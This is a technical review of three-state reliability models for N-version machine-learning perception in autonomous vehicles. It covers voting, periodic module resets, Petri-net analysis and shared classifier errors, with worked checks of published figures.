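# Three-state reliability models of AI perception in autonomous vehicles and robots: healthy, compromised and non-operational modules

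## What the three states mean and where the idea comes from

Three-state reliability models treat a machine-learning component as working normally (healthy), working badly (compromised) or not working at all (non-operational), and use the probability of each state to estimate how often a whole system will be wrong. Since 2023, researchers at the University of Tsukuba and the University of Luxembourg have applied these models to the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, the software that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of nearby cars, people and signs. A perception module is a unit of this software that contains one or more trained models. The researchers study multi-version, or N-version, systems, in which several different modules perform the same task and a simple component called the voter determines the final output.

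Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, tested such a system on a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car followed another vehicle along a single lane, using versions of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. To damage a detector, the researchers overwrote weights (the learned numbers inside the network) in a randomly chosen layer with values between −100 and 300. The damaged detector kept running and drew boxes around supposed objects, many of them wrong. When it was the car's only detector, the car hit another vehicle in nine out of ten runs. When two healthy detectors ran beside it and the voter required two of the three to agree, the car completed all twenty runs, ten with each of two line-ups, without a collision. Twenty clean runs on one short route are still compatible with a true crash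 rate of up to about 14 percent, but that is far below nine in ten.

### Healthy, compromised, non-operational

A healthy module (state H) works as designed but still makes mistakes. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) trained three image classifiers on photographs of German traffic signs. Each undamaged classifier misread between 4 and 8 percent of the test images, with an average of 6.3 percent. In the reliability models, p denotes this normal error probability.

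A compromised module (state C) still produces outputs, but a fault or an attack has raised its error probability to p′. After the researchers changed one weight in each sign classifier, the average error rose to 24.0 percent, so the classifiers were still right about three times in four. A non-operational module (state N) produces no outputs. Some papers call this state failed, faulty or non-functional.

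Whether a module is healthy (H) or compromised (C) depends on what causes its errors as well as on its error rate. A detector that misses pedestrians in fog has a higher error rate but no fault, so by these definitions it stays healthy. Wen and colleagues also assume in their 2024 paper that the sensors deliver correct data.

State N is easy to notice from outside. No answer arrives by the deadline, an ordinary failure detector registers the missing answer, and the voter switches to a rule for the remaining modules. State C produces no such signal, since the answers keep arriving on time and in the right format. An attacker has good reason to keep it that way, because a module that stops responding soon gets restarted. A moving car also has no correct answers against which to check its detectors. Even if it did, a single mistake would be limited evidence of compromise, because on the traffic-sign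 figures a wrong answer is about 3.8 times as likely from a compromised classifier as from a healthy one.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation* (Mendonça, Machida and Völp, 2023) models a system that resets modules on a schedule. The system cannot tell healthy modules from compromised ones, so it picks one at random. With two healthy modules and one compromised, two resets in three go to a healthy module. In a later driving simulation, Wen and colleagues instead gave compromised modules a two-thirds chance of selection, which assumes some way of telling the two states apart.

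### Output reliability, availability and safety

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) lists reliability, availability and safety as separate attributes of a dependable system. In ordinary engineering use, reliability is the probability that a system runs for a given period without failing, and availability is the share of time it can do its job. Safety concerns harm to people and property.

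The perception papers mostly compute something narrower, output reliability. Machida (2025), in a talk on dependable machine-learning systems, defines it for a two-module system as the probability that the system does not output errors. This definition counts a skipped output as a success. Suppose that over 1,000 camera frames the voter passes on 880 correct descriptions and 20 wrong ones, and gives nothing for the other 100 because the modules disagree. Output reliability is then 98 percent, although the car had a correct description for only 88 percent of the frames.

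Whether a skipped output should count as a success depends on what the car does without one. In the CARLA tests, the car kept the same speed and acceleration when an output was skipped. When Wen and colleagues took one detector offline and left one healthy and one damaged, the voter needed both to agree, and the car crashed in six runs out of ten with one pairing and seven with another. They attribute the crashes to the two detectors disagreeing about the vehicle ahead when the car was already moving and close to it. An output-reliability formula would count each of those disagreements as a success. The 2025 paper states that its favourable result for two-module systems does not hold where skipping is unsafe, and that safety-critical systems usually limit the number of skips in a row.

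### The working vocabulary

A state-transition model lists the states a system can be in and the transitions between them. Here, a module goes from healthy (H) to compromised (C), from compromised to non-operational (N), and back to healthy after a repair. A scheduled reset can also return a compromised module to healthy. For a system of several modules, it is enough to count how many are in each state. The triple (2, 1, 0) means that two modules are healthy, one is compromised and none is non-operational, and a three-module system has ten possible triples. Each transition has an average waiting time. "Mean time to failure" here is the average time from when a module becomes compromised to when it stops working, not from the start of service.

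Most of these waiting times are exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of a module changing state doesn't depend on how long it has been in its current state. If modules take 1,000 seconds on average to become compromised, a healthy module has about a 1 percent chance of becoming compromised in the next ten seconds, whether it started a minute ago or last week. The probability of staying healthy for t seconds is e^(−t/1000), so about 37 percent of modules stay healthy for 1,000 seconds.

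The assumption makes the equations tractable, but there are reasons to distrust it. Hiroshima University's *Evaluating systems that keep running under attack* points out that attacks come in correlated bursts. The shape of the distribution can also change the conclusions drawn from a model. In *A Markov Regenerative Model of Software Rejuvenation Beyond the Enabling Restriction*, Carnevali, Paolieri and colleagues (2022) analysed one model of ageing software twice, with the same average times but different distributions. When the times to error and failure clustered around their averages, the best interval between restarts was 1,300 hours. When the times were exponential, there was no best interval because the software scored better the less often it restarted.

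Steady-state probability is the long-run share of time that a system spends in a state. If a module's average cycle has 60 minutes healthy, 30 compromised and 10 non-operational, the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In these models, overall reliability is the average of the output reliabilities for each system state, weighted by the steady-state probabilities. This average describes long-run operation, so a car that begins every trip with freshly loaded modules should be more reliable than the average for a while.

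Majority voting with three modules requires two to agree. For a traffic sign, modules agree when they give the same label. For object detectors, agreement needs a definition. The CARLA study required the same label and an overlap between the two boxes of more than 80 percent of the total area they cover.

The strictest voting rules come from research on Byzantine faults, in which a component may behave in any way, including maliciously. In the classical result, tolerating f faulty components requires 3f + 1 components in total, of which 2f + 1 must agree. If r components may be resetting at the same time, these numbers rise to 3f + 2r + 1 and 2f + r + 1. Mendonça and colleagues follow these rules, so they study systems of four modules (f = 1, no scheduled resets) and six modules (f = 1, r = 1). The later papers use only three modules and assume the voter is reliable.

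Rejuvenation resets a module by reloading it from a safe copy in memory. It is reactive when it happens after the module stops, and proactive when it runs on a schedule regardless of the module's state. The module produces no output while it reloads. Reloading clears corrupted memory and removes an intruder, but it does not fix the vulnerability the intruder used, so the same attack can work again unless the system loads a different version of the module.

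### What can go wrong, and what by assumption cannot

The faults in these models are either accidental or deliberate. Accidental faults occur when high-energy particles strike a chip and flip bits, or when memory is corrupted in some other way. Attackers cause deliberate faults by exploiting flaws in the software frameworks that run neural networks, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and Caffe. Drawing on earlier security research, both papers by Wen and colleagues list what these flaws allow: denial of service, crashes from exhausted memory, wrong classifications from corruption of the classifier's memory, and complete takeover of the program. The 2025 paper adds adversarial samples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to produce a mistake. These fit the scheme awkwardly because they change the image and leave the module unchanged.

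Mendonça and colleagues also assume that attackers compromise one module at a time, and that a compromised module eventually stops working if nobody resets it. The first assumption may not hold for the framework attacks, because a flaw in PyTorch is present in every module built on it, including all three traffic-sign classifiers in the 2025 experiments.

Wen and colleagues assume that the voter and the reset mechanism never fail and cannot be attacked. They argue that both are simple enough to build in hardware or to place inside a small, formally verified piece of system software. That is a reasonable engineering aim, but every published reliability figure is conditional on achieving it.

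### From ageing software to stealthy intruders

The pattern of a good state, a worse one, a stop and a restart is older than its use in perception. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995), from AT&T Bell Laboratories, examines programs meant to run continuously, including one that collected telephone billing data. Such programs age as they leak memory and accumulate small internal errors, until they hang or crash. The paper proposes deliberately stopping the program at a quiet moment and restarting it clean, and derives the conditions under which this reduces downtime and saves money.

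Their model has four states, which Dohi, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, restate as highly robust, failure-probable, failed and rejuvenating. These closely resemble H, C and N, but a program in the failure-probable state is more likely to crash, whereas a compromised module is more likely to be wrong. Dohi and colleagues also assume that the operator can observe when the program enters the failure-probable state and can start the restart timer then. Nobody can observe when a perception module becomes compromised, so its timer has to run whatever state the module is in. Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995), in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, had already modelled restarts at fixed intervals. They used a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as timed events occur,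 and the perception papers use a closely related method.

The idea of a hidden compromised state comes from security research. In *Characterizing Intrusion Tolerant Systems Using a State Transition Model*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Wang and colleagues (2001) describe a server under attack with nine states, from good and vulnerable through active attack to several kinds of managed or unmanaged failure. The worst is "undetected compromised", where the defences have not recognised the attack and the service is no longer guaranteed. In one of their examples, a sample file shipped with a Microsoft web server let anyone with a browser read text files elsewhere on the machine, including customers' card numbers. If nobody notices the intrusion, the server is in the undetected compromised state. They also argue that effects matter more than causes, since a system has to survive the damage long before anyone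 knows whether an attacker or an accident produced it. State C follows the same reasoning, covering both the effects of a stray particle and those of a hacker. In *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes*, Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues (2004) then modelled intrusion and response as a random process, so that they could use steady-state analysis to quantify security.

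Mendonça, Machida and Völp combined these ideas in a model of learned perception in 2023. They cite neither the Bell Laboratories paper nor the nine-state model. Their references lead to later work on rejuvenation and to research on Byzantine faults, so their model shares ideas with the intrusion models, but the references give little evidence that it derives from them. They added one error probability for a module in the healthy state and a higher one for the compromised state, and connected both to a voting rule.

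### The older alternative: a part works or has failed

Reliability studies of vehicle hardware usually use two states. In *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022) model each sensor and computing unit as either operating or failed, with exponential failure times and no repair. The system works as long as at least M of its N units work. In their numerical example, a computing unit fails after 10,000 hours on average and a sensor after 100,000.

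If each of three units is still working with probability r, at least two are working with probability 3r²(1 − r) + r³, or 3r² − 2r³. This exceeds r, the probability for a single unit, only while r is above one half. At one failure per 10,000 hours, r falls to one half after about 6,900 hours. From then on, three computing units that need a working majority are less likely to survive than one unit alone. Julitz and colleagues find a similar reversal for their full system of sensors and computers. They also find that systems needing only one working unit out of three last longest, but set these aside because the last working unit would have nothing to compare its output with.

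"Two out of three" therefore means different things in the two traditions. In the hardware reliability formula, it means that at least two units still work. In the perception models, it means that at least two outputs match, and compromised modules still vote. A two-state calculation needs only failure rates, but a three-state calculation also needs p, p′ and a measure of how much the modules' errors overlap on the same inputs, because two modules that make the same mistake can outvote one that is right.

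## How a module moves between states, and what periodic resets change

### One module that restarts only after it stops

The simplest case has a single module and no scheduled resets. The module stays healthy for an average time m_H, then compromised for m_C, then non-operational for m_N while it restarts, and the cycle begins again. An average cycle lasts m_H + m_C + m_N. Over many cycles, the share of time in each state is therefore that state's average duration divided by the length of the cycle:

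share healthy = m_H / (m_H + m_C + m_N)

The shares for the other two states have m_C or m_N in the numerator. The formula depends only on average times, so it holds whether or not the times are exponentially distributed.

Wen and colleagues set both m_H and m_C to 1,523 seconds in their 2025 paper, a figure they take from work by Oboril and colleagues on recorded drives. They estimate the restart at half a second. A cycle then lasts 3,046.5 seconds, and the module spends 49.99 percent of its time healthy, 49.99 percent compromised and 0.02 percent non-operational. With the error probabilities from their traffic-sign experiment (p = 0.0629 and p′ = 0.2404), and counting a silent module as a failure, the reliability is

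0.49992 × (1 − 0.0629) + 0.49992 × (1 − 0.2404) = 0.8482

The published value is 0.848211, and the same sum with unrounded inputs agrees with it to all six digits.

When the restart is this fast, m_N hardly matters, and the reliability depends almost entirely on the ratio of m_H to m_C. If both were 1,523 hours, the reliability would still be about 0.848. The figure follows from assuming that a module stays compromised for as long as it stays healthy, so it doesn't measure how often modules become compromised. In 2023, Mendonça and colleagues had assumed 3,000 seconds for m_C, which they describe as roughly twice the time to compromise, and 3 seconds for the restart. With those inputs, a module is compromised 66 percent of the time.

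Unlike in ordinary engineering, a shorter mean time to failure, m_C, improves reliability here. A crash is the only way out of the compromised state, so a module that crashes sooner is repaired sooner. If m_C fell from 1,523 seconds to 152, reliability would rise from 0.848 to 0.921. If an intruder deliberately avoided crashing the module, the module would stay compromised permanently, and reliability would fall to 1 − p′, or 0.760.

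### The Petri net

For several modules, both groups of inputs go into a Petri net. Each token in the main part of the net represents one module, and events called transitions move tokens between places. The main places are Pmh (healthy), Pmc (compromised) and Pmf (non-operational). The net for three modules starts with three tokens in Pmh.

| Transition | What it does | Delay in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
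| Tc | Healthy to compromised | Random, average 1,523 s |
| Tf | Compromised to non-operational | Random, average 1,523 s |
| Tr | Non-operational to healthy (reactive rejuvenation) | Random, average 0.5 s |
| Trc | Reset clock runs out | Fixed, 300 s |
| Trj1 | Takes a compromised module offline for a reset | None |
| Trj2 | Takes a healthy module offline for a reset | None |
| Trj | Returns the reset module to healthy | Random, average 0.5 s |

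Without scheduled proactive resets, the net consists only of Tc, Tf and Tr. The columns headed "without rejuvenation" in the 2025 results refer to this version, which still restarts a module once it stops.

The clock for proactive resets is a small separate net with one token. The token waits in the place Prc for exactly 300 seconds, and then the transition Trc moves it to Ptr. The clock is connected to the modules through guards, which are conditions on the token counts that must hold before a transition can fire. A token in Ptr allows the transition Tac to place a reset request in Pac. That request allows the clock to restart, so the next 300 seconds begin even if the reset has to wait.

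A reset may have to wait because another guard blocks Trj1 and Trj2 while any module is non-operational or already resetting, so a crashed module comes back before the system takes a working one offline. Once the guard allows it, either Trj1 or Trj2 fires at random, with weights equal to the shares of compromised and healthy modules among those running. With three healthy modules, the reset goes to a healthy one practically every time. The chosen module spends half a second on average in a place called Pmr, where it produces no output, and then returns to Pmh.

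The 2025 version is the better basis for rebuilding the net. In the 2023 table, the guard for Tac requires a request or a reset to exist already, so the first reset could never start. The text of the 2023 paper describes the intended rule, a token in Ptr, and the 2025 table states it correctly.

### Why a fixed clock needs more than a Markov chain

In an ordinary continuous-time Markov chain, the future depends only on the present state. Tc, Tf and Tr meet this condition because their delays are exponential. The reset clock does not, because what is likely to happen next also depends on how much time is left on the clock. The triple (3, 0, 0) omits this information, so it describes three healthy modules in the same way whether the clock has 10 or 290 seconds left.

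*Cost-Effective Software Rejuvenation Combining Time-Based and Inspection-Based Policies* (Carnevali, Paolieri and colleagues, 2025) places such models in a wider class called Markov regenerative processes. In these processes, there are certain moments when the future depends only on the current state, although between those moments it can also depend on the past. Here those moments come each time the clock restarts. Between restarts the modules behave like an ordinary Markov chain, so the probabilities can be calculated one interval at a time. The calculation starts with the probabilities of the system states just after a reset, follows them for 300 seconds, applies the next random reset, and repeats until the probabilities change in the same way in every interval. The long-run probability of a state is its average probability over one such interval.

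Both teams used the program TimeNET. According to its manual, *TimeNET 4.0* (Zimmermann and Knoke, 2007), the exact numerical method allows at most one fixed-delay transition to be active at a time. The net meets this condition because Trc is its only fixed-delay transition.

Treating the time between resets as exponentially distributed instead of fixed would make the mathematics easier, but it would overestimate how long a module stays compromised. For a single module reset every 300 seconds on average, the compromised share of time is about 14 percent with random timing, against 9 percent with fixed timing. Random resets sometimes come so close together that the later one achieves little, and sometimes leave long gaps in which a compromised module keeps running.

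### What a reset every 300 seconds achieves

The effect of a fixed reset interval on one module can be worked out by hand. Let m be the mean time to compromise and T the reset interval. Just after a reset the module is healthy, and after t seconds it is still healthy with probability e^(−t/m). The healthy share is the average of this probability from 0 to T:

healthy share ≈ (1 − e^(−T/m)) / (T/m)

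For T = 300 and m = 1,523, T/m is 0.197 and the healthy share is 0.908, compared with one half without scheduled resets. Weighting the two error probabilities accordingly gives a reliability of 0.9207, close to the published 0.9202.

The formula leaves out two small effects. A module sometimes becomes compromised, crashes and returns to healthy within the same interval, which raises the healthy share to 0.913 and the reliability to 0.9217. The module is also offline for half a second in every 300 seconds, which lowers reliability by 0.0015, to 0.9202.

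When T is much shorter than m, the compromised share is roughly T/(2m), because a module that becomes compromised does so on average halfway through the interval. Halving the interval therefore halves the time spent compromised, but it doubles the time spent offline. If a reset takes d seconds, the loss from compromise is about (p′ − p)T/(2m) and the loss from being offline is about (1 − p)d/T. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

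T ≈ √(2md(1 − p)/(p′ − p))

With the 2025 inputs, the best interval between resets for one module is about 90 seconds, which gives a reliability of about 0.927. If a reset took 3 seconds, the best interval would be about 220 seconds. Mendonça and colleagues also find a best interval, 400 to 450 seconds, for six modules with 3-second resets and different error rates.

Scheduled resets work without detecting a compromise, and they help most against an intruder who never crashes the module. Without a crash, reactive restarts never happen and reliability falls to 0.760, as above. A reset every 300 seconds keeps it at 0.919, almost the same as when compromised modules do crash.

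Periodic resets help each module less when there are three modules. The clock resets one randomly chosen module per interval, so a given module waits 900 seconds on average between resets. If each module became compromised and crashed independently of the others, each would be healthy about 75 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for a single module on the same clock. In the published model, however, the modules are not independent.

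### One module at a time, or each on its own clock

A Petri net with three healthy tokens and an average delay of 1,523 seconds on transition Tc can be read in two ways. Each module may have its own clock, so that three healthy modules together run three times the risk of one, or all the modules may share one clock, so that only one at a time is on its way to being compromised. In TimeNET, the user chooses between these with a setting on each exponential transition. Zimmermann and Knoke call the first option "Infinite Server" and the second, which is the default, "Single Server".

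The papers' tables of inputs do not list this setting, but the published reliabilities are precise enough to identify it. Without scheduled resets, the one-at-a-time version has a simple solution. The probability of the state (i, j, k) is proportional to

m_H^i × m_C^j × m_N^k

If each module has its own clock, the same expression has an extra factor, 3!/(i! j! k!), which counts the ways of assigning the three modules to the states. With m_H equal to m_C and a very short restart, the two versions give these probabilities:

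| Compromised modules out of three | One at a time | Each on its own clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% |

Both versions average 1.5 compromised modules. Combining these probabilities with the reliability that Wen and colleagues calculate for each state gives 0.903190 for the one-at-a-time version, which matches the published figure exactly. Separate clocks would give about 0.876. The one-at-a-time version scores higher because it spreads probability evenly across the states, and the paper's formulas give higher reliability when all modules are healthy or all are compromised than when they are mixed.

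The 2023 result for four modules, 0.8233, is also closer to the one-at-a-time version (0.8223) than to the version with separate clocks (0.873). In that paper, the time spent compromised is longer than the time spent healthy, and the choice of version then has a much larger effect on how the modules are distributed across states. All four are compromised at once 51 percent of the time in the one-at-a-time version and 19 percent of the time with separate clocks.

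The two versions also give different averages with scheduled resets. With the 2025 inputs and a reset every 300 seconds, the average number of compromised modules is 0.35 in the one-at-a-time version and more than double that, 0.75, with separate clocks. A reader who applies the 1,523 seconds to each module, as the papers' wording suggests, would therefore overestimate how much the resets help.

Mendonça and colleagues do state part of this, the assumption that attackers can compromise only one module at a time. That assumption fits an attacker who works through the modules in turn. It also means that three healthy modules together are no more exposed than one, so each added module makes the others safer. It doesn't fit particle strikes, because every module's memory is exposed all the time. If the three modules could be compromised independently, the first compromise would come after 508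 seconds on average instead of 1,523. Neither the one-at-a-time assumption nor independence fits a flaw in a framework that all three modules share.

The same setting is harder to justify for Tf, because it means that only one of three compromised modules can progress toward a crash at a time. The fault model includes no mechanism by which memory corruption in one module would delay a crash in another.

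Unlike the perception models, models of replicated software multiply the rate at which a single copy develops errors by the number of healthy copies. *Quantitative evaluation of software rejuvenation of a pool of service replicas* (Scommegna, Becattini and colleagues, 2024) models eight copies of a cloud service, each of which ages independently and develops errors after 240 hours on average. When all eight are healthy, the first develops errors after 30 hours on average. The system also inspects each copy before resetting it, using a test that is right 90 percent of the time, whereas the perception models choose which module to reset without checking its state.

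### How much depends on exponential times

For a single module without scheduled resets, the shape of the distribution does not affect the shares, because their formula uses only averages. With resets, the shape matters a great deal, because the healthy share depends on how many modules become compromised within the first 300 seconds.

The published healthy share of 0.9202 could be too low or too high, depending on how the time to compromise varies around its average of 1,523 seconds. If damage has to build up, that time might consist of four equal exponential stages in sequence. Fewer than 1 percent of modules would then become compromised within 300 seconds, compared with 18 percent for a single exponential time, and the healthy share would be 99.8 percent. If instead half of all compromises took 100 seconds on average and the other half averaged 2,946 seconds, the healthy share would be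 63 percent.

The best reset interval is just as sensitive to the assumed distributions of times between states. Carnevali and colleagues fitted distributions to assumed but realistic statistics for a network controller, which on average develops errors after 240 minutes and fails 840 minutes later. The best reset interval was 420 minutes with the fitted distributions and 600 minutes with exponential distributions that had the same averages. The effect was even larger in their 2022 model, where the best interval disappeared.

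Wen and colleagues argue that the time to compromise should be random because operating systems shuffle the layout of a program's memory. An attacker has to adapt an exploit to each new layout and so can't rely on succeeding after a short, fixed time. This is a good reason for the time to vary, but a weaker one for giving it an exponential distribution, under which an attacker who has worked for twenty minutes is no closer to success than one who has just begun.

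Under that assumption, resetting a healthy module also has no benefit. Its chance of becoming compromised in the next minute is the same before and after the reset, and the system loses the module's output for half a second. Resets help only when they happen to reach a compromised module. If damage instead builds up in stages, resetting a healthy module is worthwhile too, because it clears the stages already passed.

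Rates may also change with what the machine is doing. Fantechi, Gori and Papini (2022), in *Runtime reliability monitoring for complex fault-tolerance policies*, treat software failure rates as variable. One kind of failure becomes more likely with every request the program receives, and another in proportion to processor load. A perception computer probably has a higher load on a crowded street than on an empty road. If so, a constant rate understates the risk on the crowded street, where perception errors are also more likely to matter.

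### Missing paths and imperfect resets

The net has no direct path from healthy to non-operational, so a module must become compromised before it can stop. But denial of service and memory exhaustion, both on the papers' list of attacks, can stop a healthy module. The omission is harmless if a restart takes half a second, because one direct crash per hour would make the module unavailable only 0.014 percent of the time. If a restart took a minute, that figure would be about 1.6 percent, which is not negligible next to a normal error rate of 6 percent.

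The model also has no path from compromised back to healthy except through a crash or a reset. This suits a corrupted weight, which stays in memory until something overwrites it, but not a passing disturbance, such as an altered road sign that is in view for ten seconds. A module that encountered such a sign every 1,523 seconds on average would be affected 0.7 percent of the time, but in the model it is compromised half the time. Passing disturbances need a separate, much shorter duration in the compromised state.

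In a 2025 talk, Machida describes each object detector as degrading gradually from healthy to compromised to faulty, but the net has a single jump from p to p′. A module whose errors increased slowly would have no definite moment of compromise, and one value of p′ would have to represent every level of performance from slightly worse than healthy to useless.

The model assumes that every reset succeeds and that a freshly reset module is as hard to compromise as a new one. Fantechi and colleagues also assume that a restart returns reliability to its initial value, though they note that the faults may still be in the program. Assuming full recovery is reasonable for memory that has filled up or decayed over time, because the damage has to build up again from nothing. But an attacker can repeat a known attack. If repeating it took 100 seconds on average, a module reset every 300 seconds would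 be healthy only 32 percent of the time, instead of 91 percent.

The equations therefore describe the best case, in which each reset loads a different version of the module, as Wen and colleagues suggest. If a system reloads the same version each time, the model needs a separate value for the time to compromise after a reset, probably a shorter one.

### Cars that start each trip with fresh modules

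All the reliability figures so far are long-run averages. If a car loads clean modules every time it starts, how well these averages apply to it depends on the length of the trip.

For one module with the 2025 inputs and no scheduled resets, the probability of being healthy after t seconds is very nearly ½ + ½e^(−2t/m). It starts at 1 and closes half of the remaining distance to its long-run value every 528 seconds, or about nine minutes. Averaging over the trip gives the following reliabilities:

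| Trip length | No scheduled resets | Reset every 300 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| 10 minutes | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| 30 minutes | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| 60 minutes | 0.867 | 0.920 |
| Long run | 0.848 | 0.920 |

A five-minute trip ends before the first scheduled reset is due. On a ten-minute trip, scheduled resets add about one percentage point. The published comparison shows a gain of about seven points, from 0.848 without them to 0.920 with them. For private cars on short trips, most of that seven-point gain comes from switching the car off and on again.

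The long-run figures suit a robotaxi or warehouse robot that runs all day, a car whose computers only sleep between trips, or a car in which damage to the module's stored copy survives a restart. For other vehicles and robots, the same net can produce figures for each trip. TimeNET offers what Zimmermann and Knoke call transient evaluation, which follows a model from its starting state to a chosen end time.

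The driving simulations in the 2025 paper begin with three healthy modules, but on a compressed timescale. Wen and colleagues ran trips of about 30 seconds, with a mean of 8 seconds to compromise and a further 16 to failure, and a reset every 3 seconds. With a mean time to compromise of 1,523 seconds, the equivalent trip would last about 95 minutes, with nearly ten minutes between resets. They did not shorten the half-second reset in proportion, so one of the three modules was offline for about a sixth of the drive, compared with one six-hundredth of the time in the mathematical model.

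## From module states to system reliability: voting, shared errors and published results

The Petri net gives the share of time π(i, j, k) that a system spends with i healthy, j compromised and k non-operational modules. Expected reliability is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by a score R(i, j, k), the probability that the voter does not output an error in that state:

E[R] = Σ π(i, j, k) × R(i, j, k)

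A single module scores 1 − p when healthy, 1 − p′ when compromised and zero when stopped. With several modules, the scores also depend on the voting rule and on how often the modules are wrong about the same input.

### The voting rules

In the 2025 model of Wen and colleagues, the voting rule depends on how many modules are running. With three, the voter outputs an answer that at least two of them give. With two, both must agree, or the voter skips the output. With one, the voter outputs that module's answer. The same rules apply to systems built with only one or two modules.

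The formulas count an error whenever two modules are wrong, as if two wrong answers always matched. But one classifier might read a 30 km/h sign as 50 and another might read it as 80. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) points out that a majority voter has no answer when three models name three different classes, and examines voters that also use each model's confidence and reliability. A real voter would therefore skip some outputs that the formulas count as errors, so the scores are slightly pessimistic in this respect. The three-module formulas contain no skips because they count the output as correct when at least two modules are right and as an error otherwise.

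Mendonça and colleagues use the stricter Byzantine rules in their 2023 model, so three modules must agree in the four-module system and four in the six-module system. The system outputs an error only when that many modules are wrong together. If four modules split two against two, the voter skips the output, and the researchers count this as a success. But if two of the four modules are down, the voter also has too few votes to output anything, and they score that state zero. This inconsistency has little effect on the results, because restarts take only three seconds.

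### Measuring how far errors overlap

Wen and colleagues describe shared errors with a number α. If E₁ and E₂ are the sets of test images that two classifiers misread, then

α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / max(|E₁|, |E₂|)

where the bars count the images in a set. They calculate α for each of the three pairs of classifiers and use the average, 0.370. Two modules that each misread a share p of the images are then both wrong on a share αp.

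Machida defines α differently in his 2025 talk, as the probability that one model is wrong given that the other is. The denominator is then the number of errors made by one chosen model, rather than by whichever model made more. The definitions agree when both models make equally many errors, but otherwise they can give very different values. In a test on 10,000 handwritten digits in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019), one classifier made 109 errors and another made 293, with 82 in common. Dividing 82 by 109 gives an α of 0.75, and dividing it by 293 gives 0.28.

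An α of zero means that two modules are never wrong together, not that their errors are independent. Independent modules with the same error rate p are both wrong on p² of the inputs, so α equals p. The value 0.370 is therefore almost six times the value expected from independent errors for healthy sign classifiers (0.063), but only about one and a half times that for compromised ones (0.240).

### Why separately built modules fail together

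Engineers build multi-version systems in the hope that separate teams or training methods will make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this on ordinary programs and found that it did not hold. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) recounts that programs written by different people for the same specification sometimes contained the same mistake, and that later experiments also found this, with varying percentages of common faults.

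Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this can happen even when the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two independently built versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so joint failures are more common than p² even though nobody copied anybody.

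A simple example reproduces the traffic-sign figures. Suppose a tenth of the images are hard, perhaps because of glare or dirt, and a classifier misreads 48 percent of these and 1.7 percent of the rest. Its overall error rate is then 6.3 percent. Two such classifiers are both wrong on 2.3 percent of the images, compared with 0.4 percent if their errors were independent, and α is 0.37. Differences in image difficulty alone can therefore explain the measured overlap in errors.

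Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that come from different development methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between the difficulties under the two methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Different sensors might achieve this more easily than different neural networks that read the same camera image. Glare in that image reaches all the networks, while darkness hampers a camera but leaves lidar largely unaffected.

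Voting can still reduce failures when the voters share errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs written by AI agents on a million inputs each. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, averaged over all 17,296 possible triples. Voting therefore removed about two-thirds of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, it would have removed more than 99.8 percent, leaving an average of less than one.

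### When the vote loses to its best member

Machida's 2019 study shows that majority voting can also increase errors. In classifying 10,000 handwritten digits, a neural network made 109 errors, a random forest 293 and a support vector machine 296. If these errors had been independent, a majority vote would have made about 15. Based on the measured overlaps between the errors, it would make 193, nearly twice as many as the neural network alone.

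The vote corrects the best classifier on the 20 images where only that classifier is wrong, but overrules it on the 104 images where it is right and the other two are both wrong. Voting therefore raises the number of errors from the best classifier's 109 to 109 − 20 + 104 = 193. Machida uses the same comparison to derive the general condition that three modules beat the best one only if the best is alone in being wrong more often than it is alone in being right.

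His overlap figures for Belgian traffic signs imply a similar loss, since majority voting would make about 230 errors on 2,520 images, compared with 130 for the best classifier. Of three neural networks, one read all 45 stop signs correctly, but the other two misread the same two signs and would have outvoted it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes summarizing such results by the fraction of the expected reliability gain that voting achieves, where the expected gain assumes independent failures. For Machida's digits, the average classifier has a reliability of 0.9767. Voting would raise this to 0.9985 if failures were independent, but it raises it to 0.9807, achieving 18 percent of the expected gain.

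In *Architecture-based Software Reliability incorporating Fault Tolerant Machine Learning*, Nafreen, Bhattacharya and Fiondella tested a formula that predicts the reliability of voting using the correlation between each pair of classifiers. The classifiers used data from simulated aircraft engines to predict when an engine needed maintenance. The formula's errors relative to the vote's measured reliability ranged from −0.09 to +0.11, and it gave no valid answer for 18 of 200 data points. The complete software was less reliable with voting (68.5 percent) than with the best classifier, a support vector machine, alone (74.0 percent).

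The best evidence for object detectors comes from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026). They ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator and counted errors object by object, including missed objects and false detections. For each combination of detectors, they calculated coverage, the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty, the share that all of them get right. A voter can't recover an object that every detector gets wrong, and a reasonable voter won't discard one that all get right, so the reliability of a vote should lie between certainty and coverage.

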